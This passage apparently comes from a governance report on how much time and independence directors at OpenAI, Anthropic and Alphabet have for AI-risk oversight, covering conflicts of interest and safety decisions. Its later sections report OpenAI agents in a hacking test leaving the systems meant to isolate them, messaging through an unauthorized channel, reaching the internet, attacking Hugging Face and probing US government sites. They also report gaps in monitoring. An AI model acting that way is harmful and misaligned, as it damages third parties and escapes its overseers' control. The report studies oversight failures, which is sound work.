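The next table changes one assumption at a time for the sitting chief executive. The third column assumes she gives this board all the hours she has left, and the last column caps those hours at 250. Figures for AI risk are rounded down.

| Change | Hours left | Hours for AI risk, if she gives all of them | Hours for AI risk, if she gives at most 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
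| None | 250 | 62 | 62 |
| She works 65 hours a week | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She works 75 hours a week | 500 | 125 | 62 |
| Main job takes 65 hours a week | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main job takes 55 hours a week | 500 | 125 | 62 |
| Two other boards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No other board | 500 | 125 | 62 |
| Other board takes 350 hours | 150 | 37 | 37 |
| Other board takes 150 hours | 350 | 87 | 62 |
| 10% of the work concerns AI risk | 250 | 25 | 25 |
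| 50% of the work concerns AI risk | 250 | 125 | 125 |

The estimate of her remaining hours is fragile because it is a small difference between large numbers. An error of five hours a week in either direction, about 7% of her capacity, would reduce it to zero or double it. Public documents don't show whether a particular chief executive works 65 or 75 hours a week, so the method can't produce a reliable figure for a named person.

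If the result is zero, she may still spend time on the board, but she has to take each hour from something else and make that choice again every week.

Under these assumptions, the director spends fewer hours on AI risk when she has less time, but having more time increases those hours only if she chooses to give the board more than it normally takes. Dropping another board seat therefore lets her spend more time on AI risk but doesn't guarantee that she will.

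The retired executive's result changes little. If he worked only 30 hours a week, he would have 1,000 hours left, and joining a third outside board would reduce that to 750, three times what this board normally takes.

These results fit the limits that the voting adviser ISS applies. ISS accepts a listed company's chief executive on up to two outside boards, and the chief executive in the example is at that limit. A retired director with the maximum of five boards would still have 1,000 hours left for this one. ISS's limit for chief executives therefore leaves only just enough time for an ordinary board commitment, and a board that oversees frontier AI may need more.

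OpenAI's structure makes the problem worse for directors who run companies, since most of them now serve on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group. If the two boards together took one and a half times as long as one, a chief executive with 250 hours a year left for one board would need 375 for both, or about two and a half more hours a week.

### Objections to counting hours

Staff write the analysis, outside experts check it, and the board decides. Two full-time analysts working for OpenAI's SSC would provide about 3,600 hours a year. Five directors who each gave OpenAI 250 hours a year and spent half of them on safety would provide 625 in total. Hiring the analysts would add far more to the committee's capacity than persuading any member to give up another post.

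This is a good argument for hiring staff, but it doesn't make directors' hours unimportant. A monthly briefing from the analysts that took five hours to read and discuss would use 60 of the chief executive's 62 hours. Someone also has to decide what the analysts should look into and notice when their answers aren't good enough.

Who employs the staff also matters. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit reported one employee and paid outside professionals only for accounting ($75,163), so its directors depended on staff and advisers paid by the business. This may have changed, because the 2025 agreement with California's attorney general entitles the Foundation to the staff it reasonably needs.

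One objection to counting hours is that skill matters more. A machine-learning professor can find the weak point in a test report in an hour, while a banker might miss it after a week. If a specialist works three times as fast as a generalist, she does in 62 hours what the generalist does in 186. This objection seems right for directors with plenty of time, and it is more useful to ask about their knowledge of AI than their schedules.

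Expertise makes a director's hours more productive but can't replace them. A chief executive who sits on two other boards could realistically have no hours to give, and an expert can't find the flaw in a report she hasn't read. A specialist also has to spend some of her hours keeping up, because AI systems and the tests for them change so quickly.

Directors who normally give a board five hours a week will give it 30 in a crisis. The retired executive in the example could do this immediately, because his three boards take up only about 15 of his 40 weekly hours. The chief executive would have to cut her main job from 60 hours a week to 35. Over four weeks, that cut would total 100 hours, about 3% of her job's yearly hours. She could manage it with a good deputy and no crisis at her own company.

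So the objection holds only for a crisis that the board knows about. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Directors had no reason to clear their diaries during that week.

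Before an incident like this, a director can ask whether the company would notice if its agents started communicating through an unauthorized channel. In an ordinary month, asking might take an hour and checking the answer might take ten. A director with no spare time is unlikely to have those hours.

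## Investments and recusals: what filings, court records and press investigations show

A director's investments rarely take up many hours, but they sometimes keep the director out of a decision. They also make work for the other directors, who have to check that the company isn't overpaying a colleague's business.

Delaware law doesn't require directors to recuse themselves from deals in which they have an interest. The state's corporate statute can protect such a deal from a later legal challenge if the director discloses the interest and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith. If most of the board has an interest, this protection also requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors to approve or recommend the deal. Many companies go further and expect the interested director to stay out of the discussion and the vote.

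When a director recuses, the others have more to do than they would for an ordinary contract. They need to hear from staff without their colleague present, look at other suppliers, perhaps pay an adviser to check the price, and record their reasons. If that took six extra hours per director, five such deals a year would take 30 hours each. A chief executive who sits on two outside boards might have only about 62 hours a year for AI risk at one of them, so the deals could take the equivalent of about half that time.

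### Altman's stake in Helion

The best-documented conflicts at OpenAI involve its chief executive, Sam Altman. He used to run Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that he had built a personal portfolio of hundreds of companies. Unlike most chief executives of large companies, who own shares in the business they run, Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI. He earned $66,000 there in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarised the Journal's investigation. His wealth therefore depends on other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI.

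The largest of these holdings to become public is in Helion Energy, a start-up trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman became chairman of its board in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. No company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its conversion from a nonprofit, alleging that its leaders had enriched themselves. Under cross-examination in May 2026, Sam Altman confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire. Financial disclosures in the case put his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These figures are much stronger evidence than a journalist's estimate because they come from evidence in the case and Altman himself confirmed the Helion stake.

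A stake of that size gives Altman a strong interest in Helion's contracts. If a deal with OpenAI raised Helion's value by 10%, he would gain about $165 million, or 2,500 times his OpenAI salary for 2024.

The Journal reported that Altman had asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion when the start-up was short of cash. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the report, put the proposed round at roughly $500 million. According to the newsletter, OpenAI refused to invest but obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion then used the agreement to attract other investors. Altman could therefore have gained from the relationship despite OpenAI's refusal.

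Fifty gigawatts is about 50 times the capacity SpaceX reports for its two Colossus data centres, and Helion hasn't delivered any power to OpenAI. The rights may never be worth much to OpenAI, but they can raise Helion's value now by showing investors that it has a large potential customer.

### What Altman's recusal covered

Altman left Helion's board on 23 March 2026. He said holding both roles had become untenable as the companies considered working together on a large scale, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He kept his shares and wrote, in a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, that he would "still be recused from negotiations" because of his financial interest. Leaving the board ended legal duties to Helion that could have clashed with his duties to OpenAI, but he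 still stood to gain from a deal.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked what the recusal meant in practice. Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power.

Outside those two stages, a chief executive can still shape a deal by deciding how much electricity the company needs, how soon it needs it, and whether to bet on unproven technology. If Altman told his staff that OpenAI needed tens of gigawatts from new sources by 2035, fusion would look more attractive even if nobody had mentioned Helion. And even if Altman took no part in discussing the deal, the employees who analysed it would know that he owned a third of Helion.

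His testimony also contains evidence that the recusal had some effect. Altman knew that OpenAI had made a second agreement with Helion in March 2026 but wasn't familiar with its details, as one would expect if colleagues had kept him out of it. But the recusal also meant that Altman, who spends more time on energy than almost anyone else at OpenAI, couldn't help the other directors judge a potentially enormous energy contract.

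Public accounts don't name the people who refused the Helion investment or approved the agreements. If Group's board decided without Altman, at most eight directors were left in March 2026. The Journal reported that some directors and employees had been unaware of his proposals on Helion and a rocket company, or uncomfortable with them. Directors who were unaware of a proposal could not have insisted on a recusal.

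### Reddit, Stoke Space and SoftBank

Altman took part in another deal despite having a financial interest in it. In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay for access to posts on Reddit, a discussion website in which he held a large stake. OpenAI disclosed that he was a shareholder, and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his role in negotiating the $200 million agreement. Altman replied that it came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context.

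The board had a sensible reason, since a negotiator who understands a dispute can settle it faster. But a reader of OpenAI's announcement would probably have assumed that Altman stayed out of the talks. A company can accurately report who led and who approved a deal but omit a conflicted director's role in the negotiations.

The rocket company in the Journal's report was Stoke Space, in which Altman has invested through his family office. He approached it in the summer of 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space, GeekWire reported, citing the Journal. The Journal also reported, based on one unnamed person, that he had asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, to join a Helion funding round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. If the claim is accurate, SoftBank might have thought that agreeing would help its talks with OpenAI. Recusal from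 board votes wouldn't address that conflict, because OpenAI wasn't a party to the Helion investment and its board had nothing to vote on.

On 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee asked Altman for documents about OpenAI's handling of potential conflicts and cited Helion. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine the same issue before OpenAI sells shares. Lawyers can draft the replies, but directors have to agree on them, which leaves the directors less time for other work.

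### OpenAI's unpublished policy

Altman's investments were a problem for the board before any of these disputes. According to the Journal, some of the directors who dismissed him in November 2023 felt they knew too little about his start-ups to tell how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. The board that replaced them assigned an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts. In March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale finished investigating the dismissal, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

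OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its policy, the Journal reported, so the public can't check how Altman's two-stage recusal compares with what the policy requires. The announcement shows that OpenAI recognised the problem, but not what directors must disclose, who decides whether an interest is serious, or whether a recused director may brief the people who will vote.

The IRS publishes a sample conflict-of-interest policy for nonprofits, which gives an idea of what these policies usually contain. A director with an interest in a deal discloses it and the relevant facts, may give a presentation, and then leaves while the others discuss the matter and vote. The chair can appoint someone without an interest to look for alternatives. The remaining directors approve the deal only if they can't reasonably get a better one elsewhere and consider it fair and in the nonprofit's interest. Directors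 also sign a statement each year that they have read the policy and agree to follow it.

If OpenAI's policy worked like this, Altman could explain his view of the energy market to the board before it voted on Helion. The board could then use some of his knowledge, but he could also influence the vote. Publishing the policy would show whether OpenAI thought it more important to use his knowledge or to limit his influence.

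If OpenAI publishes a prospectus, it will probably have to describe its agreements with Helion, because Altman's stake is far above the 10% limit for exemption. It might not have to describe its dealings with Stoke Space if his stake there is small.

### Directors whose companies deal with OpenAI

Investments aren't the only source of conflict, because several directors run businesses that buy from OpenAI, compete with it or might supply it.

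Bret Taylor's company, Sierra, which investors valued at $10 billion in September 2025, builds its customer-service agents on models from several developers, including OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI released AgentKit, a set of tools that companies can use to build their own agents. Sierra is therefore a customer of OpenAI and also competes with it for some buyers.

Taylor's conflict is harder to manage because he chairs both boards. The chair usually sets the agenda and decides how long the board spends on each item. If Taylor withdrew from a discussion of agents for businesses, someone else would have to run that part of the meeting. He would also have to decide which other discussions the conflict covers. For example, a discussion of agents' security would concern Sierra's business as well as OpenAI's, because an agent that can issue refunds can be tricked into issuing them to a thief.

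Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, which sells access to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced that its users would be able to build and share custom chatbots, which Poe already offered. Eleven days later, D'Angelo and three other directors dismissed Altman. Some commentators suspected a commercial motive. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to a product dispute. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since three directors with no stake in Quora voted the same way. But there was no published record of how the board had handled Poe.

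D'Angelo also sits on the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee delayed a model, Poe would have to wait a few weeks for it, but could still sell rival chatbots and might attract customers leaving ChatGPT. It isn't clear whether he would gain or lose, so it is hard to say when he should recuse himself.

Adebayo Ogunlesi's conflicts involve more money. His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, invests in the things OpenAI needs most, such as power plants and data centres. It and BlackRock helped set up the AI Infrastructure Partnership, an investment group that includes Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. In October 2025, the group agreed to join in buying Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. If OpenAI wanted to rent space from Aligned, Ogunlesi would have an interest on both sides of the contract, and his partners would include xAI, a competitor of OpenAI.

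If Group's board had to approve a data centre that Aligned would build and Helion would power, Ogunlesi and Altman would both have to withdraw. That would leave seven of the nine directors, four of whom run other companies. The seven would need extra hours to make up for the absence of the two people who know the most about infrastructure and energy.

### Anthropic's directors and their shares

At Anthropic, by contrast, the outside directors' best-documented investments are in the company itself. The table gives the holdings that Financial Express reported from Anthropic's prospectus, valued at the offer price of $83.

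| Director | Shares | Value at $83 | Related interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | $0.8 million | A charitable fund he set up might buy up to $300 million of shares in the offering |
| Chris Liddell | 9,410 | $0.8 million | He and his wife might buy up to $3 million through a trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | $14.6 million | Most of the shares belong to a company he controls |
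| Yasmin Razavi | 0 | $0 | Funds run by her firm, Spark Capital, own shares |

Razavi's total of zero is the most misleading figure, because the prospectus leaves out the Anthropic shares held by several Spark funds. She is a general partner at Spark and a managing member of the entities that run those funds, but she disclaims ownership of the shares. Spark first invested $75 million in 2023, and by autumn 2026 its stake was worth $7 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Private Equity International's *Spark Capital poised to see about 12x return on $777m Anthropic bet*, which drew on the prospectus, put the total investment at $777 million. A twelvefold return on that would be about $9.3 billion.

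Venture-capital partners usually share about 20% of their funds' profits. On a profit of $8.5 billion, Spark's partners would together receive about $1.7 billion. Razavi's portion isn't public, but she led the 2023 investment, so it is probably worth far more than any other outside director's shares.

Venture funds also have to sell their shares eventually to return money to their own investors. Shareholders who invested before a listing typically agree not to sell for several months afterwards. If Anthropic's board had to decide in the week before such a restriction ended whether to hold back a model, Spark would have a strong reason to prefer an early release. Razavi isn't on the safety and risk committee, but she would vote if the question went to the full board.

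Narasimhan, who is on that committee, bought most of his shares. Financial Express reported that Bodhi LLC, a company he and his wife own, paid $9,999,614 for 16,977 preferred shares, a purchase the prospectus disclosed as a related-party transaction. Bodhi now holds exactly ten times as many ordinary shares, so it appears to have paid about $59 for each. Anthropic insiders sold shares at $25.90 in April 2026, the month Narasimhan joined the board. The higher price suggests that he invested in the May funding round, when he was already a director.

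At the offer price, Bodhi's shares were worth about $14.1 million, 41% more than it paid. If Narasimhan and Liddell delayed a model and the share price fell by 10%, Narasimhan would lose about $1.5 million on paper, far more than Anthropic pays him in a year.

Hastings's position is unusual because the fund that expressed interest in buying shares is donor-advised. He can recommend how to invest and give away the money, but he can't take it back. If the fund bought the full $300 million of shares, a 10% fall in the price would leave $30 million less for charities without reducing Hastings's own wealth. He might still care about the loss, since he presumably set up the fund to support causes he values.

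Recusal can't resolve the conflict created by directors' shareholdings. A company asks a director to withdraw when his interest differs from that of its shareholders, as it would for a director with ties to Novartis if Anthropic bought something from that company. Owning Anthropic shares gives a director the same interest as other shareholders, which investors generally want. But Anthropic's directors must also weigh its public purpose, and a dangerous release could raise the share price while harming everyone else. If every director who owns shares withdrew from safety decisions, Anthropic would have almost nobody left to make them.

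The ban on owning shares prevents financial conflicts of interest among Anthropic's trustees, but not among the directors they elect. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested".

Anthropic avoids one common source of recusals. Amazon and Google are its suppliers and together own about 28.4% of it, but Razavi is the only investor on its board, NDTV's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion Debut Rewrites Venture Capital's Playbook* reported. A director from either company would have to leave whenever the board discussed that company's computing contracts, which are among Anthropic's largest decisions.

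### Alphabet's venture investors

At Alphabet, conflicts are most likely to come from the four directors who work at investment firms. In July 2025, for example, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI coding tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of his colleagues. Alphabet director John Doerr chairs Kleiner Perkins, a venture-capital firm that had led a $65 million investment in Windsurf in January 2024, so the firm's funds stood to gain from the payment.

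Whether Alphabet had to describe the deal in its 2026 proxy statement depends largely on whether Doerr's indirect stake in the start-up reached 10%. Readers can check how Alphabet treated the deal in the statement's related-party section.

Nasdaq requires a company's audit committee, or another group of independent directors, to review related-party deals. Alphabet's audit and risk committees have the same three members. Even if none of them has outside investments, checking whether a payment to a colleague's portfolio company was fair takes time they could spend on AI risk.

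A recusal affects Alphabet's board less than Anthropic's because Alphabet has ten directors and Anthropic has six. If Doerr withdrew from a vote on a start-up, nine directors would remain, including six independent directors, and the board would still have three other professional investors. A recusal is a greater loss when only one director understands the subject, as with Ogunlesi and infrastructure at OpenAI.

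### Recusal as a safeguard and as a loss

Defenders of the present system can point to Helion, in which Altman had a large interest. He withdrew from the decision, and OpenAI turned down an investment he wanted. Boards also need people with industry experience, who usually have investments in the industry. On this view, a recusal is evidence that a director declared an interest and that the company took it seriously. A lack of recusals could mean that directors have no conflicting interests or that they don't declare them.

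Critics can point to the same case, because Altman's recusal applied to two stages of a process that he could influence throughout, and Helion still got an agreement that made it more attractive to investors. Recusal also removes the director's knowledge from the discussion. Each recusal may be right on its own, but a director who withdraws from decisions about energy, data centres and chips takes no part in most of an AI developer's largest decisions.

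The evidence supports Altman's defenders on the votes themselves, but it supports his critics on what happened beforehand. OpenAI's refusal to invest is good evidence that Altman couldn't always get what he asked for. But the Journal's report and his own testimony indicate that he kept bringing companies he owned to OpenAI, and someone else had to manage the conflict of interest each one created. An agreement not to propose deals with his own companies would save the other directors more time than a stricter recusal rule.

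### Recusal from safety decisions

No director at OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet is publicly known to have withdrawn from a decision about AI safety because of an outside interest. The closest case is Paul Christiano's recusal, which applies to his government job, not to his work on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

The lack of public examples isn't strong evidence that no director has recused themselves from a safety decision. Companies record recusals in board minutes, which they don't publish, and usually disclose them only when a deal or lawsuit requires it. Recusals over Helion became public in both ways. A safety committee that delayed a model with one member absent would have no duty to disclose the absence.

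Safety decisions also don't fit the usual test for a conflict, which is whether a director has a stake in the other party to a contract. A model release has no other party, but many companies gain or lose from it. Poe might sell the model, Sierra might build on it, and a data-centre owner might earn more from heavy use. If every such interest counted, half of OpenAI's non-employee directors could have to withdraw from most release decisions.

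Some interests are direct enough to justify recusal. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded the AI security start-up Gray Swan. If he still has a stake and OpenAI relied on Gray Swan's tests to show that a model was safe, he would be judging evidence from his own company. He could withdraw from that part of the discussion, but the committee would then have to assess the tests without the member most qualified to interpret them.

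OpenAI has relied more on keeping people off the committee altogether. Altman left it in 2024, and the attorneys general later barred the committee's chair from Group's board. These exclusions take no meeting time and don't depend on anyone declaring an interest, but they cover only the jobs that OpenAI and the attorneys general anticipated.

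## Safety decisions: what the record shows directors doing

Some information is public about several AI risk decisions that directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet faced or could have faced. Where directors acted late or not at all, they may have lacked time, or management may never have sent them the warning. They may also have seen the warning but lacked the power to respond, or chosen not to.

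One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask whether the same directors would have decided differently with twenty spare hours a week. If they probably would have, lack of time is a good explanation. It is a poor one if the warning never left an engineering team, unless a director would have used the extra hours to look for warnings.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the board afterwards.

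Helen Toner, one of the three who left, described the directors' reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

According to *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. The book also reports that around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. No executive mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the outside directors learned of it when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them on the way out.

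Both examples mainly suggest that directors lacked information rather than time, since another hour in that six-hour meeting wouldn't have helped. But Toner found the first discrepancy by asking for documents, which a director with no time to spare might not have done.

The directors had some weeks to consider dismissing Altman. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo, at their request, about Altman's conduct. He later testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. Toner said the directors had told almost nobody beforehand because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

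In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's investigation into the old board's dismissal of Sam Altman, but not the full report. According to the summary, the board acted within its discretion, but it moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

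That finding conflicts with Toner's account less than it seems to, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety processes can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them.

The directors' largest problem was their lack of practical authority. They could legally dismiss Altman, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. More preparation might have won over some staff and investors, but the directors had chosen to act in secret, which ruled out most of that preparation.

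Outside commitments affected the board in two ways, though neither Toner nor WilmerHale's summary blamed the outcome on the directors' other jobs. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, among them the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to avoid conflicts with his AI investments, and Will Hurd, who was running for president. The board hadn't replaced them, so a majority took four votes instead of five. Toner's post at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also caused friction. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper there that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint, and by her account Altman then tried to push her off the board.

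Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of OpenAI's new directors, rejected Toner's complaint that executives left things out. They wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. OpenAI reported five hours a week for each of them in 2024, which is consistent with nearly daily contact if that meant a short call most days. But calls with executives don't test whether the executives leave things out.

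The dispute reached a jury in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that a director who had voted to dismiss Altman was one of three witnesses on a single day who suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

### The Safety and Security Committee's 2024 review

In May 2024 several leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, released that month, into about a week. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the report is right, it was the testers who were short of time, and directors couldn't have read the results any earlier than the tests produced them.

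On 28 May OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Its members were four directors, including Altman and Taylor, and five of OpenAI's technical and policy leaders. Zico Kolter, who later became the committee's chair, joined the board in August, when most of the 90 days had passed.

OpenAI published the committee's recommendations on 16 September and said it was adopting them. They called for independent governance of safety and security, stronger security, more openness about safety work, more collaboration with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for building and monitoring models. To meet the first recommendation, OpenAI turned the SSC into what The Decoder described as an independent supervisory body. Executives would brief it on safety evaluations before major releases.

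At five hours a week, each director would have had about 64 hours for all of OpenAI's business during the review. That is enough time to question staff about their proposals but not to check independently whether the existing safeguards worked. The new committee was more independent without Altman and the staff, but it no longer had members who worked on safety full-time.

OpenAI said that the SSC and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model it released four days before publishing the recommendations. It didn't say when directors received the assessment or what they asked about it, so it's unclear how closely they studied it.

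Kolter has since provided better evidence of what the committee does. In Fortune (2025) he said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed how the committee already worked. He declined to say whether it had ever held back a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified that, besides making the two formal requests for delay, the committee had often asked for more data before its final review, which had also delayed models. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that OpenAI had not pushed back.

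Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the SSC has some authority and will use it. It also suggests that members make time for the papers they receive, since people rarely ask for more data about a report they haven't read. But Kolter is one member, probably the best informed, and public accounts of his testimony omit the models' names and the length of the delays.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

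OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated began leaving each other messages in a shared software service | Nobody |
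| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required" | The staff responding |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents crashed the service | Security leaders, who didn't grasp the significance of the message board |
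| 7 July | Testing resumed | Staff running the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 19–20 July | An alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Security staff |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | The SSC, which was receiving briefings |

The first public reference to the SSC's involvement is in the disclosure of 21 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure controls and their effects on research, and that the committee was overseeing the incident review. A week later, the company added that it would go through the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders.

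OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't understand what the message board meant, so the directors very probably didn't either. Lack of information best explains the directors' apparent inaction in the eight weeks between the late May sighting and the July alert. A committee that met once a quarter might not have met in that period.

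Directors' time could still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour. Before July, the monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal coding by agents, but not the hacking tests behind the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. A director could have found this gap in the spring by asking which uses of OpenAI's models were not monitored. It's unclear whether anyone asked. If a director did and accepted a vague answer, the problem was a lack of persistence or expertise rather than time.

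After the intrusion, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. No part-time director can take part in a decision made that quickly, but directors can decide beforehand what counts as severe, how soon they must hear about it, and whether a run may restart without them.

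OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its safety governance processes had reviewed the investigation and the fixes, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) provides independent oversight. The report doesn't describe any question the committee asked or any change it required.

Not For Private Gain comes closest to blaming directors' lack of time. It doubted that a committee made up entirely of part-time directors, with no known staff of its own, could oversee safety decisions on this scale. It did not claim that this had caused the intrusion. OpenAI has publicly answered questions about oversight by saying that the SSC was supervising the review. That answer covers what happened after 20 July, but the critics also ask about May and June.

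Staff changes may have affected what directors learn. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Analysts now work beside the engineers, which The Next Web noted as an advantage. But a director who used to get one assessment from one team may now have to collect several, from people whose managers also want to ship the product.

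### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its most capable models several times between August and September 2026. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model then in development, and that it would slow the model's development as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework is OpenAI's policy on when models need extra safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training, which it attributed to both Astra and the Hugging Face intrusion in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level.

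On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after it disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again in future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Three days later it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

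None of these three news reports mentions the SSC or the board. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's executives decide, while the SSC can review a decision and the board can reverse it. When executives stop a model themselves, the directors may have nothing to reverse. The public accounts would look much the same whether the SSC asked for the GPT-6.1 delay, approved it, or heard about it afterwards. These episodes are therefore weak evidence about whether the directors had enough time, but they do show that OpenAI's staff and executives were willing to stop some work.

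Toner called the September decision a good one in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), but she doubted that companies would keep making such choices with "a competitor breathing down their neck". She also said that there is no settled science of developing AI safely and that all the companies are improvising. She points to the companies' willingness and knowledge, and neither would improve much if directors gave up their other jobs.

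#### An overdue update

The Preparedness Framework provides the best circumstantial evidence of directors' inattention. OpenAI committed to reviewing it at least once a year and updating it before any model reached a critical level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI hadn't changed the text since April 2025. When OpenAI classified Astra as critical, the framework still described the company's structure before the recapitalization and contained no safeguards for critical models.

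Lack of information can't explain this, because the framework is public and any director could have read it in an evening. Lack of authority is also an unlikely explanation, because the SSC oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Reviewing a policy has no urgent deadline, so busy directors could easily put it off. But OpenAI promised to review the text each year, and it may have done so without changing anything. The SSC may also have asked for an update that staff were slow to write. On 18 August, after the incident, OpenAI said that it would revise the framework. An earlier revision might have helped prevent the incident.

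In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU rules. Critics noted that it leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model at the critical level and applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases. An internal research model drove the attack on Hugging Face, so the narrower policy would largely not have covered it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the SSC reviewed the new policy or the company's contract with the Pentagon.

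Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September, said that rapid advances made its job "more important and more challenging than ever". He was describing the work's difficulty, but harder work usually takes more hours. Taylor seemed to see the Foundation's role as smaller. When a lawyer asked him at the trial in May whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a grant-making organisation. He was right that the Foundation isn't a research laboratory, but its committee is supposed to check the corporation's safety work. If its directors see it mainly as a grant-maker, they may not use spare hours for oversight.

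### Anthropic's policy rewrite

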